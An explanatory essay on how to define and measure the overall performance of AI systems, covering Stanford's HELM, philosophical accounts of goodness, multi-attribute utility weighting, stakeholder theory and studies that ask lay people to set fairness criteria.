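# Evaluating AI systems as a whole: how to define and measure overall performance

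## What it means to say that an AI system performs well

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how good it is. In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, the philosopher Michael Scriven defines evaluation in general as the process of determining merit, worth or significance. AI evaluators usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, such as a thousand exam questions scored by the percentage answered correctly. Anyone can then compare two systems on the same tasks. Evaluators also hire experts to attack a system, watch how customers use it, or ask customers what they think of it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that may suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and adds that they cannot meet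 every objective an evaluation might have.

An attribute is a respect in which a system can be better or worse, such as accuracy or cost. A measure is the test or statistic that stands for an attribute. The two are easy to confuse because a measure usually has the same name as its attribute. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University reported "fairness" scores for language models. They calculated some of these scores by rewriting test inputs in a different dialect of English and recording how accurate each model remained. A model could do well on that test and still treat people unfairly in ways the test does not measure. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a benchmark for "mathematical ability" differs from a ruler because it measures something abstract indirectly, with no definite unit. The same work cites a review by Bean and colleagues, who found that more than half of the benchmarks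 they examined used a contested definition of the concept being measured, or none at all.

A profile is the full list of a system's results on each attribute, before anyone combines them. For example, a school report that gives a mark for each subject but no average is a profile of a pupil.

### Three meanings of "holistic"

A holistic evaluation sets out to cover everything that matters about a system. Researchers use the word for three rather different products.

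Some evaluations produce a profile. The evaluators cover as many uses and attributes as they can and present the results in a large table, which the reader has to interpret.

Sometimes evaluators use a formula to turn each system's profile of results into a single published score. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), for example, ranked language models by the share of head-to-head comparisons each model won.

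Overall performance can also mean an overall judgement, in which a person uses or inspects the system and gives a single verdict, without necessarily scoring the parts. Teachers call this "holistic" grading when they mark essays. The closest example in AI is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, although its 2023 leaderboard also used automated tests.

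A profile, a computed score and a person's overall judgment can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an assistant is accurate and cheap to run, but so long-winded that people stop reading its answers. A profile will show this fault only if it includes a measure of length. A computed score may hide it because high accuracy offsets it. Someone who has used the assistant for a week will mention it immediately, but may well be unable to say how much accuracy would make up for it.

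### Stanford's HELM

The word "holistic" became common in AI through HELM, which a team of about fifty people at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in November 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) lists three elements of holistic evaluation: broad coverage with an acknowledgment of what is missing, measurement of many attributes, and standardization.

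To get broad coverage, Liang and colleagues started from a taxonomy of the things people might want a language model to do, then chose what to test. Each use, or "scenario", combined a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about news in English. They picked 16 core scenarios and added 26 narrower ones for particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation. Starting from the taxonomy made it possible to see what they had left out. Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022), listed some of the omissions: languages other than English, newer applications such as copywriting, and measures of how people and models work together. Liang and colleagues wrote that it is "neither possible to consider all the scenarios nor all the desiderata", so an evaluation that is holistic in their sense is incomplete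 by definition and must show what it leaves out.

The second element was a reaction to benchmarks that recorded accuracy and little else. HELM had seven "metrics", which in the vocabulary above are attributes, each with measures of its own:

- accuracy
- calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right)
- robustness (whether it copes with typos and similar disturbances)
- fairness
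- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of its 16 scenarios and seven metrics. The other metrics revealed problems that accuracy alone would have missed. On a test of questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-highest accuracy, 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the inputs were altered. On another test, which checks for stereotyped answers, the three most accurate models were the only three whose biases on ambiguous questions matched common social prejudices.

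HELM standardised evaluation by putting every model through the same scenarios in the same way. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of its core scenarios, and two well-known models, Google's T5 and an early model from Anthropic, had no test in common in the papers that introduced them. HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations and raised the average to 96.0%. Prompt format alone can change a score substantially. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% on a multiple-choice test when the researchers put each answer option in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when they listed the options together as in an exam. Two laboratories using different formats could therefore honestly report very different scores for the same model.

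The evaluation produced a grid of scores for each model. Liang and colleagues did not combine these into a single number because, they argued, no one way of combining them could satisfy all preferences or reflect all values. They still thought single numbers were useful in practice, as GDP and calorie counts are.

Testing this broadly required about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processors. A year later, in HELM Lite, Liang and colleagues tested only capabilities. They left safety to a separate benchmark and dropped calibration because many newer models no longer exposed the probabilities it requires. They also dropped robustness and fairness because the simple measures of both had moved closely with accuracy. That is reasonable on average, but it misses exceptions such as the fall from 72.6% to 38.9%. The name has spread to other kinds of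 models. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project's current documentation, lists "holistic evaluations" of image generators, medical models and audio models. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers keep the code and existing leaderboards running but will add no new evaluations to those leaderboards.

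### Good as what?

A reader needs a standard to judge from a grid of scores whether a model is good. Philosophers have worked out where such standards come from largely by thinking about knives, cars and doctors.

Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" does not work like "red". Suppose I can see that a distant object is red but not what it is, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together we know that it is a red car. We could not learn that something is a good car by combining "it is good" and "it is a car" in this way, because what counts as good depends on the noun. "Big" behaves similarly, since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach concluded that nothing is just good or bad and "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so".

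He did not think this made "good" vague or a matter of taste, and compared it to "the square of". You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but each number still has a definite square. Likewise, once you know that a hygrometer is for measuring humidity, you can tell a good one from a bad one however you feel about hygrometers. Someone who does not know what hygrometers are for does not really know what "good hygrometer" means, only how to find out. Some philosophers reply that "good" also has a proper use without a noun, as in "pleasure is good". This matters a great deal in ethics but rather little for tools, because nobody who calls a translation program good means that it is good in the way pleasure might be.

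According to Scriven, we learn what makes a good apple or a good clinic separately for each kind of thing. Judging a clinic takes specialist knowledge, because the evaluator must know what equipment a clinic needs this year. So the first job in many evaluations is to work out the criteria that a noun such as "clinic" implies.

In *The Varieties of Goodness*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) distinguished several kinds of goodness that "good" can refer to, depending on the noun it describes. Three of them are relevant to AI.

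A tool has instrumental goodness when it serves its purpose well. The chapter *Instrumental and Technical Goodness* adds that the purpose alone does not settle what "well" means. Suppose a man carving meat wants smooth slices. It follows logically that the knife that cuts more smoothly is the better knife. The claim that a *sharper* knife cuts more smoothly is a separate one about cause and effect, and it could be false. The wish for smooth slices is the man's own, but given that wish, there is a true answer about which knife is better, and he can get it wrong.

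Technical goodness is being good *at* something, such as chess or running. In some activities that is all that matters, but the professions usually serve a further purpose. Society has doctors in order to cure the sick, and a doctor's skill counts as skill only so far as it serves that purpose. Von Wright therefore treats brilliant examination results as a symptom of a good doctor but not proof of one. The same applies to AI. One test in HELM Lite uses questions from the US medical licensing examinations. A high score is evidence that a model would be useful to a clinic, as good grades are for a young doctor, but it may be weaker evidence because examiners designed the questions for human candidates.

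Beneficial goodness, the subject of the chapter *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, belongs to whatever promotes the good of some being, as exercise does. Judging it requires knowing a thing's effects and whether those effects are part of that being's welfare. Something can be instrumentally good without being beneficial. For example, a chatbot whose purpose is to keep people talking might serve that purpose superbly and leave its users lonelier. Wiggins (2009) looks for an order among von Wright's varieties of goodness and, following von Wright's own suggestion, takes the central case of something good to be a being's faring well. Anyone who agrees will want to know whether people fare better for having an AI system before asking how it scores.

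Von Wright also noticed that English distinguishes a *poor* tool from a *bad* one, a distinction that applies well to AI evaluation. A hammer whose handle keeps breaking is poor, while one that drives nails efficiently but damages the wood is bad. Similarly, low accuracy makes a language model poor, and toxicity makes it bad. High accuracy doesn't answer the objection to toxicity, because that objection isn't about how well the model does its job.

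Judging whether something performs well requires a noun that implies a purpose. This is difficult for general-purpose AI systems because the same model drafts contracts, tutors children and repairs software. Geach remarked that the word "thing" is too empty to set a standard of goodness, and "AI system" is only slightly more specific.

One solution is to divide a kind of thing into narrower kinds, each with a single purpose. Von Wright imagines a carving knife that cuts mutton well and pork badly. We can call it both good and not good, in different respects, or we can call it a good mutton knife and a poor pork knife. HELM's scenarios do much the same for language models, so a model can be good at summarizing news and less good at sorting comments. But von Wright thought it dogmatic to assume that every kind splits into a definite number of single-purpose sub-kinds, and the assumption looks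 hopeless for language models because users keep finding new things to do with them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) makes the point with a children's story in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outside. The paper argues that benchmarks that researchers present as tests of general ability have the same problem because they are "inherently specific, finite and contextual".

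Another approach is to treat "general assistant" as a role, like that of a general in an army. Von Wright observes that a good general must be good at a whole range of tasks, or at some of them, and that "conducting armies" is too simple a description of that range. People can still tell good generals from poor ones. This seems the more promising model for AI, though it gives only a loose standard. It rules out an assistant that is very bad at most of what people ask of it, but it doesn't determine whether one that excels at code and writes poor poetry is better than one that does both passably.

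### When a lower score is the better one

Even when a task is well defined and the score is accurate, it can be unclear whether a higher score is better. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without those cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. Moonshot presented the drop as an advantage. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

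The same release came with a coding score of 65.7%, which Moonshot wanted to be high, and a false-claim rate of 8.3%, which it wanted to be low and which was down from 23.4% for the earlier K3. Whether a higher percentage is better depends on what people want the model for and what they fear from it.

Nor can hacking scores simply be treated as "lower is better". K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, so by that rule the new model would be much worse than the old one, which is not how Moonshot presented it. The company also argued that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, which requires some of the same ability to find flaws. Its stated aim is closer to keeping the score under a ceiling. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. The uncut version would have given attackers more than they could get from that model, and the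 released version does not. By this standard, harm starts to mount between 81% and 90.5%, while a rise from 33% to 50% might be harmless or even welcome. Someone who runs an old hospital server and cannot patch it may consider any rise harmful.

### How much, and to whom

Moonshot gave up some hacking ability for some safety. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much each counts. The standard formal treatment of such questions is multi-attribute utility theory, which decision analysts developed for choices with several competing aims, such as where to build an airport. In its simplest version, a value function turns each result into a number from 0 (the worst under consideration) to 1 (the best). Each attribute also has a weight, which represents how much it matters to go from the worst result to the best on that attribute, relative to the same change on the others. The weighted values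 add up to the option's utility. Suppose accuracy ranges from 70% to 90% and cost from $5 to $1 per thousand questions, with value rising evenly along each range. Model A, with 90% accuracy at $4, gets values of 1 and 0.25. Model B, with 80% at $1, gets 0.5 and 1. For a buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on cost, A's utility is 0.775 and B's is 0.65. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are 0.55 for A and 0.80 for B. The models tie when accuracy has a weight of 0.6. Two buyers can therefore agree on every measurement and still choose differently. Under the theory neither is mistaken, because the utility represents the preferences of whoever supplied the weights.

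It therefore matters who supplies them. Stakeholder theory, from business management, holds that those who run a firm should consider everyone who can affect it or whom it affects, not only its shareholders. An AI system's stakeholders include its developer and paying customer, but also the job applicant whose CV it sorts and the owner of that hospital server, even though these last two may never use it. Scriven partly supports this view when he says that we judge products against their users' needs rather than their makers' intentions. People with different needs can rightly judge the same product differently. Von Wright points out that a knife with a small handle is better for someone with small hands, and Liang and colleagues say that an organisation putting a model on mobile phones should care more about efficiency than others need to. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*,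 would involve stakeholders earlier. They treat the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement, in which people with different perspectives can debate what a concept means before anyone builds a test for it.

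## Deciding whose interests the evaluation should serve

Someone has to decide whose weights to use before anyone can set them. Management theorists have argued since the 1980s about the similar question of whose interests a company's managers should consider. *Strategic Management* (Freeman, 1984) defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect an organisation or is affected by it.

Freeman wrote for managers who felt besieged. His first chapter describes an imaginary executive, Bob Collingwood, who has to deal within two weeks with a bill on factory closures, a demonstration about air pollution, a coalition of consumer groups and a union, while sales are down 15 percent. Collingwood can handle each crisis individually but has no way of planning for them together.

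A firm has an obvious practical reason to consider groups that can affect it. Freeman's reason for adding groups that the firm merely affects was also practical. Some groups that had no influence on firms twenty years earlier had since gained it, largely because firms had ignored how they were affecting those groups. Similarly, job applicants whom a CV-sorting program rejects have little say over it today, but they may sue its developer next year or press for a law.

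This makes the definition very wide. Freeman deliberately set aside whether all stakeholders have an equally good claim on the firm. A group was "legitimate" in his managerial sense if it was worth a manager's time, "regardless of the appropriateness of their demands". By that standard, a criminal gang that tries to trick a hospital's AI system into releasing medical records is a stakeholder. Evaluators should test the system against the gang but give no weight to what the gang wants. Freeman's definition is therefore a good guide to whom an evaluator should consider, but it doesn't settle whom the system should serve.

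Donaldson and Preston (1995), in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation*, separated three claims that had been made under the same name. The descriptive claim is that managers attend to many groups. The instrumental claim is that firms that do so perform better by ordinary standards such as profit. The normative claim is that these groups' interests matter in their own right. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. A researcher could test the first by observing how AI developers make decisions, and the second by comparing developers who consult patients with developers who don't, but neither study would show that patients are owed a say.

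Donaldson and Preston thought the normative claim was the fundamental one. This matters in practice because a developer who consults patients only to avoid lawsuits has a reason to stop once the lawyers say the risk has gone. The theory's boundaries "remain contentious", according to Phillips, Barney and colleagues in *Stakeholder Theory*.

### Power and legitimacy

Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, tried to narrow Freeman's definition by asking which groups managers notice. They proposed that managers give most attention to groups with power, legitimacy and urgency, and less to groups with only one or two of these. A group has power if it can get its way with the firm, legitimacy if people generally regard its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim is important to the group and needs prompt attention.

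Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads patients' online messages, puts the urgent ones first and drafts replies. Four groups have an obvious interest in how well it works. The table ranks them first by power and then by legitimacy, which here means how much a group stands to lose from a system it did not choose.

| Group | Power over the system | Rank by power | Claim on the system | Rank by legitimacy |
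|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Can cancel the contract | 1 | Has a budget to spend well | 4 |
| Doctors and nurses | Can ignore its advice | 2 | Answer for the care they give | 3 |
| Patients who send messages | Can complain | 3 | Could die if it misses an emergency | 1 |
| Patients who telephone instead | May not know it exists | 4 | Could wait longer while staff answer messages | 2 |

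The exact order in the last column is debatable, but the two rankings are close to opposites, and they can lead to different purchases. Suppose assistant A saves each doctor 40 minutes a day and misses 3% of urgent messages, while assistant B saves 25 minutes and misses 1%. If patients send 1,000 urgent messages a year, A misses 30 and B misses 10. Management has a reason to prefer A because it pays for the doctors' time, but the patients have a much stronger reason to prefer B.

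The patients who telephone may side with management, because the time doctors save on messages could go to answering the phone. So even an evaluator who ranks groups strictly by legitimacy finds that the top two want different things, and still has to decide how much weight to give each group's interests.

Mitchell, Agle and Wood would call the patients who telephone "dependent" stakeholders, because they have a legitimate and urgent claim but no power. The original example was the people and wildlife around Prince William Sound after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, who had to rely on the company's goodwill or on more powerful groups to speak for them. The three tests of power, legitimacy and urgency were meant to explain which stakeholders managers pay attention to, which is a descriptive question in Donaldson and Preston's sense. An evaluator who uses them to decide who *should* count will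 give groups extra weight for being powerful.

In practice, many AI evaluations consult none of the four groups. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) criticise audits of machine-learning systems for relying solely on researchers and practitioners, who can miss problems that appear only once people use a system. For example, no test of the assistant's accuracy would reveal a lengthening telephone queue. Yurrita and colleagues propose that people with different standpoints negotiate over a shared diagram, which places values with a common motive next to each other and values in tension opposite each other. Privacy is next to security, for instance, but opposite explainability, because explaining a decision may mean disclosing the data behind it.

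### Jensen's objection

Some economists think that trying to serve several groups at once is confused. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, so a manager needs a single objective to act purposefully. For example, a developer told to make an assistant as fast as possible and as safe as possible has no instruction for cases where making it faster would make it less safe.

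Jensen also complained that stakeholder theory makes managers hard to hold accountable. Stakeholder theorists refuse to say how managers should trade one group's interests against another's, so there is no way to measure how well a manager has done. A manager can then defend almost any decision by saying it balanced different interests, and Jensen suspected that this was why many managers liked the theory. AI developers who say they have balanced capability, safety and fairness are open to the same suspicion.

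Jensen proposed that firms should maximise their total market value. He based this on an economic result that holds only when there are no monopolies or externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Patients who telephone the hospital bear such a cost, so his argument does not justify leaving them out of the evaluation, whatever its merits for companies in general.

Defenders of stakeholder theory replied that critics had misread it. In *What Stakeholder Theory Is Not* (2007), Phillips, Freeman and Wicks deny that it requires managers to treat every group equally, or that it gives them a special excuse for serving themselves. A manager can as easily justify a self-serving decision as good for shareholders in the long run, and an instruction to maximise value doesn't identify which plan would do so. This is a fair point about managers, but it doesn't provide a way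 to weigh one group's interests against another's. Sundaram and Inkpen made the same complaint in *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"* (2004), writing that proponents of stakeholder views had failed to offer an "empirically supportable alternative theory".

Multi-attribute utility gives a better answer. The buyer in the earlier example, who put a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on cost, has two aims but a single-valued objective, which is all Jensen's argument requires. A hospital could also meet that requirement without weights, by accepting only assistants that miss at most 1% of urgent messages and then choosing the one that saves the most time. Jensen's argument therefore has much less force against people who say how they trade off their aims than against people who leave the trade-offs unstated.

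Explicit weights also partly address the worry about accountability. If a developer publishes its weights before testing, anyone can tell if it changes one from 0.7 to 0.4 after seeing the results. But the developer can still choose weights that suit its product from the start, whereas outsiders set a company's market value. A full answer to Jensen therefore requires someone other than the developer to set the weights. If several groups supply them, someone also has to combine their judgements, which raises further difficulties.

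### Whose preferences a leaderboard represents

AI researchers often use implicit weights without discussing whose they are. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their results on a shared benchmark. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, suggest treating the leaderboard as if it were a consumer of models whose utility depends only on rank. They acknowledge that this is deliberately artificial, since a leaderboard is inanimate, but it allows them to compare the leaderboard's "utility function" with that of a practitioner, someone who has to put a language model to use.

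A practitioner's utility rises with any gain in accuracy, other things being equal, while the leaderboard's rises only when a model overtakes a rival. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which two simple models score 78% and 81% and a much larger model leads with 92%. A small, cheap model with about 85% would suit many people, but the leaderboard gives researchers little reason to build it.

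They also differ in what they include. Most leaderboards at the time ignored the cost of running a model, so a model could rank first and still be useless to a practitioner who couldn't afford to run it. This affected independent researchers most. Typical leaderboards also didn't reward models for coping with unfamiliar text or for working equally well for different groups of people. One exception was StereoSet, a leaderboard that ranked models by how unbiased they were. People also built cheaper models without encouragement from leaderboards. For example, DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of the original's language understanding.

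Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking could satisfy all practitioners, because their needs differ. They want leaderboards to require figures on model size, speed and energy use, and to let each user choose how much each measure counts and re-rank the models.

A leaderboard with adjustable weights serves the people who set them. It would be an improvement for the hospital's management, which could give speed whatever weight it likes, but it would not help the patients, who are not choosing a model and will never visit the leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also propose reporting how a model performs for the group it serves worst. This would help outsiders, because journalists and regulators could read that figure even if a buyer ignored it.

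### What happens when evaluators ask

Most people affected by AI systems have no training in AI, and some evaluators doubt that they could contribute much to a technical assessment. Luo, Nakao and colleagues tested this in *I think this is fair* (2026, first released in 2025). They met each of 30 people without AI expertise for nearly two hours. The participants examined a simple model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. It used a well-known set of German records with 20 features per applicant, such as age, savings and whether the applicant had a telephone.

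Participants made decisions that AI experts normally make. They picked the features on which the system should not discriminate and ranked them by importance. For each feature, they chose one of eight standard fairness definitions or wrote their own, and set the most unfairness they would accept, from 0% to 100%. At the end, they could change their ranking.

The researchers analysed the answers of 26 people, who wanted to check about six features on average. Experts working with these records often check three: age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Most participants included those three, but 15 also picked the telephone, with one of them saying, "I think that's just nonsense."

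The participants also disagreed with usual practice about what fairness means. Experts often use demographic parity, which requires the system to approve the same proportion of each group, but no participant chose it for any feature. The most popular definition, with 31 of 128 choices, was counterfactual fairness, under which a person's rating should stay the same if only the feature in question were different. Another 28 choices were definitions that participants made up, mostly by combining two standard ones. Twenty people used different definitions for different features.

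People who applied counterfactual fairness to age would accept up to 6% unfairness on average, and those who wanted equal error rates for foreign and native workers would accept up to 3.2%. Both limits are stricter than common expert standards, which allow 10% or 20%.

The results show that lay people can do this work and that they raise issues experts tend to leave out. The results are weaker evidence of what the public wants. The sample was small, 29 of the 30 recruits had a university degree, and 19 were between 20 and 30 years old. No experts did the same tasks, so the comparison with experts relies on earlier publications. The participants were also not running a bank, so they could be strict without facing the consequences.

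Some of the limits would also be hard to apply. The model's test set contained only 200 people. Suppose a lender rates two groups of 100, and everyone has the same 70% chance of a good rating. The gap between the groups would still exceed the limit of 3.2 percentage points by chance nearly six times in ten, so an unbiased lender would usually fail the test. A participant who knew this might have asked for a larger sample or a looser limit.

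Luo and colleagues left out the answers of four people who thought a fair system judges applicants on whether they can afford the loan. These four wanted to decide which facts the model should use, while the study was about how its decisions turned out for different groups. The researchers explain this openly, and mixing the two kinds of answer would have muddled the analysis. Still, more than one in eight of the people they recruited would have asked a different question, so whoever designs a consultation already decides a good deal by choosing the question.

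Research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest songs, books or jobs, has a longer list of parties to consider. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, distinguish six:

- consumers, who receive the recommendations
- providers of the recommended items, such as musicians
- upstream stakeholders behind the providers, such as songwriters who earn royalties
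- downstream stakeholders, such as the children whose teachers use a system to choose their books
- the organisation that runs the system
- third parties, such as an agency that enforces the law against discrimination in hiring

Almost all evaluations look only at how well a system serves its users. A music service might please its listeners by recommending famous artists, while new artists never find an audience. Burke and colleagues would measure the service's success for listeners by ratings and reviews, for artists by royalties and exposure, and for concert venues by ticket sales.

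One proposal is that evaluators interview each group about its values, turn those values into goals specific enough to measure, and choose measures for the goals. People from the group should then check whether a higher result on each measure goes with something they would call better. The proposed sample size follows a rule from qualitative research, which is to keep interviewing until no new values or goals come up.

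Evaluators who try to account for people other than consumers will have trouble finding data, because the usual datasets contain little or nothing about them. Disclosing the measures also creates a risk, since musicians who know how a service measures them may misdescribe their songs to gain exposure. The work's examples are hypothetical, so it offers a plan for such evaluations but doesn't show how much they would change the verdict on a real system.

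The plan's first step also has a weakness. Burke and colleagues suggest starting with the organisation that runs the system, because it knows who its users and suppliers are and can help evaluators reach them. This is practical, but it lets the most powerful party draw up the first version of the list. In the hospital, management would name the doctors and the patients who send messages. Patients who telephone would be added only if someone mentioned them in a later interview.

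### Norms instead of preferences

Both weights and surveys usually record what people want. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this is the wrong standard, however many people one asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should meet the norms appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, likewise hold that developers must be able to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who have different ideas of what is valuable, and they look for principles that a fair process would produce. On either view, an assistant performs well if it does what people could reasonably accept from something in its position, whether or not it pleases them.

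A patient with a cold might ask a hospital's AI assistant for antibiotics and, annoyed to be told that they don't work against viruses, give it one star. If performing well means satisfying preferences, the assistant has done badly, yet hardly anyone would say that of a doctor who gave the same answer.

A defender of preferences can answer this case by saying that only informed preferences should count, since a patient who understood viruses would not want the antibiotics. Luo and colleagues offer some support for taking information seriously, since 10 of their 26 participants changed their priorities by the end of the session. They did so after having time to think with the definitions in front of them, not because they had learned any secret about the lender.

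This reply has more trouble with adaptive preferences, which people have trimmed to fit what they expect to get. Suppose the hospital's assistant gets answers to English speakers within a day and to everyone else within three days. Patients who speak little English used to wait a week, so they are delighted, and both groups rate the service 4.5 out of 5. A survey would miss the difference in treatment, but an evaluator who holds that equally urgent messages deserve equally quick answers would see it immediately. Telling the slower group about the gap might change some scores, but a few patients may already know about it and have long since decided that people like them should not expect more. Their preferences are informed but still a bad guide to how well the assistant treats them.

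Relying on norms doesn't fully solve this problem. If the norms come from real negotiations, people with low expectations will ask for little, and those with power will get norms that suit them. Gabriel and Keeling emphasize a *fair* process to prevent this, but somebody then has to say what makes the process fair. If the norms come instead from asking what people *could* accept, rather than what they have accepted, an ethics committee, for example, may attribute its own opinions to patients it has never met.

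People can state norms as well as preferences when asked properly. Luo and colleagues did not tell participants how the system would rate them personally, because earlier research had found that people think a system is fairer when it favours them. Participants' reasons were then mostly about how a lender should behave. Sixteen said that features such as gender and age have nothing to do with repaying a loan, and 12 objected to judging people by inherent traits or social labels. Other people can examine and dispute these reasons, which they can't do with a star rating.

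Norms are less useful for choosing between systems that all meet them. No norm of medical practice determines whether replies should be chatty or brief, and the patients who read them are the best judges of that. There is also no obvious principle that permits an assistant to miss 1% of urgent messages but forbids it to miss 2%, when meeting the stricter limit takes up doctors' time that other patients need. The hospital can reject any assistant that gives equally urgent messages unequal waiting times, but it will still have to decide how many minutes of a doctor's day it is worth using to prevent one missed message.

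## Choosing the attributes and finding measures for them

A hospital that asks managers, doctors and patients what they want from an AI assistant for patients' messages will get a long, untidy list. It might include accuracy, quick replies, a low price, privacy, explanations and less time at a screen. Some of these overlap, and some matter only because they lead to others. Decision analysts organize such lists into a tree of objectives, with what people ultimately care about at the top and ways of measuring it at the bottom.

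### Asking why it matters

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney described the method in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992). The evaluator asks why an item on the list matters, then why that reason matters, and continues until the person can only say that something matters in itself. Suppose a doctor wants the assistant to explain why it marked a message as urgent. Explanations help doctors catch its mistakes, and catching mistakes matters because a patient with chest pain could otherwise wait until morning. Asked why that wait matters, most people could only say that patients' health is important, so explanations are a means and patients' health is the end.

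Keeney puts only ends in the tree and draws a separate diagram of which means lead to which ends. One means can lead to several ends. For example, saving doctors' time matters partly because they can treat more patients and partly because they get home earlier, which the hospital may value for the doctors' own sake.

The evaluator then works downwards, asking how each end would show. A small tree for the hospital might look like this:

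- Patients' health
  - urgent messages missed per 1,000
  - minutes that callers wait on the telephone
- Staff welfare
  - hours that doctors work after their shifts end
- Equal treatment
  - gap in waiting time between English speakers and others with equally urgent messages
- Money
  - yearly cost, worked out from the cost per completed task

Strictly speaking, money is also a means, since the hospital could spend any savings on other care. But nobody can trace which patients would benefit from a saved $10,000, so it is reasonable to treat money as an end.

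Listing both a means and its end as attributes counts one value twice, which can change the choice. Take the earlier choice between assistant A, which saves doctors more time, and assistant B, which misses fewer urgent messages. If these are the only candidates, each gets a value of 1 on the attribute where it is better and 0 on the other. A hospital that puts a weight of 0.6 on doctors' time and 0.4 on missed messages gets a total of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the hospital adds "patients harmed by delay", also with a weight of 0.4, and the harm comes only from missed messages, B gets a 1 on this attribute too. Dividing the weights by their new sum of 1.4, so that they add up to 1 again, gives totals of 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B. The hospital would now choose B only because it counted missed messages twice.

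A means can still be a useful measure. Harm to patients is rare and hard to trace, so the hospital may have to count missed messages instead. If it does, it should not count harm as well.

### Five tests for a list of attributes

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave five tests for a set of attributes:

- **Complete:** it covers everything important to the decision.
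- **Operational:** people can understand and use each attribute. "Respect for patients" fails until someone says how to observe it.
- **Decomposable:** people can judge the options one part at a time. This is difficult if, for example, the value of a quick reply depends on whether the reply is correct.
- **Non-redundant:** no value counts twice.
- **Minimal:** the list is as short as possible.

The first and last tests conflict. Each added attribute makes the list more complete, but someone has to measure it and decide how much weight to give it. If an evaluator treated each of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric in HELM as a separate attribute, setting the weights would take 111 trade-offs, and few people could make that many carefully.

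Keeney and Raiffa suggest asking whether leaving an attribute out could change the decision. If every assistant the hospital is considering stores messages equally securely, it can leave security out of this comparison. It would have to add security back next year if a cheaper but less secure product came on the market. This shortcut works less well for a public benchmark, because its designers don't know which systems people will compare or what they will want.

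Real lists of attributes can easily fail the test of non-redundancy. In *Decoding Beyond the Algorithm*, Koster (2024) built a hierarchy of attributes for AI systems that detect financial fraud, and used it to compare three systems in a partly hypothetical case at the accounting firm PwC. Its six branches, drawn from a literature review, are policy, technical, organisational, social, financial and legal. Headings this broad make it hard to forget a whole area. But they are kinds of concern more than ends, and an evaluator could easily count a fine for breaking data-protection law twice, as a legal problem and as a financial one.

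AI benchmarks may overlap a lot too. Developers now publish dozens of scores with a new model, and Moonshot's results for Kimi K2.5 fill 43 rows. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) starts from the premise that benchmark scores "are clearly not independent measurements" and uses 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks to test whether some of a model's scores can predict the rest.

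Correlated scores are not always redundant in Keeney and Raiffa's sense, however. Two benchmarks of simple arithmetic count one ability twice, so an evaluator should drop one or split the weight between them. An assistant's skill at spotting heart attacks may be just as closely correlated with its skill at spotting strokes, but patients need both, so the two together deserve more weight than either alone. An evaluator can use a correlation to decide that one test will do in place of two, but not to decide how much weight to give the remaining test.

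### One good or several

How many ends a tree should have depends partly on how many things are good in themselves, which philosophers dispute. Monists about value hold that there is only one, which Jeremy Bentham took to be pleasure and the absence of pain. W. D. Ross was a pluralist, meaning he thought there were several, and in *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure in proportion to virtue.

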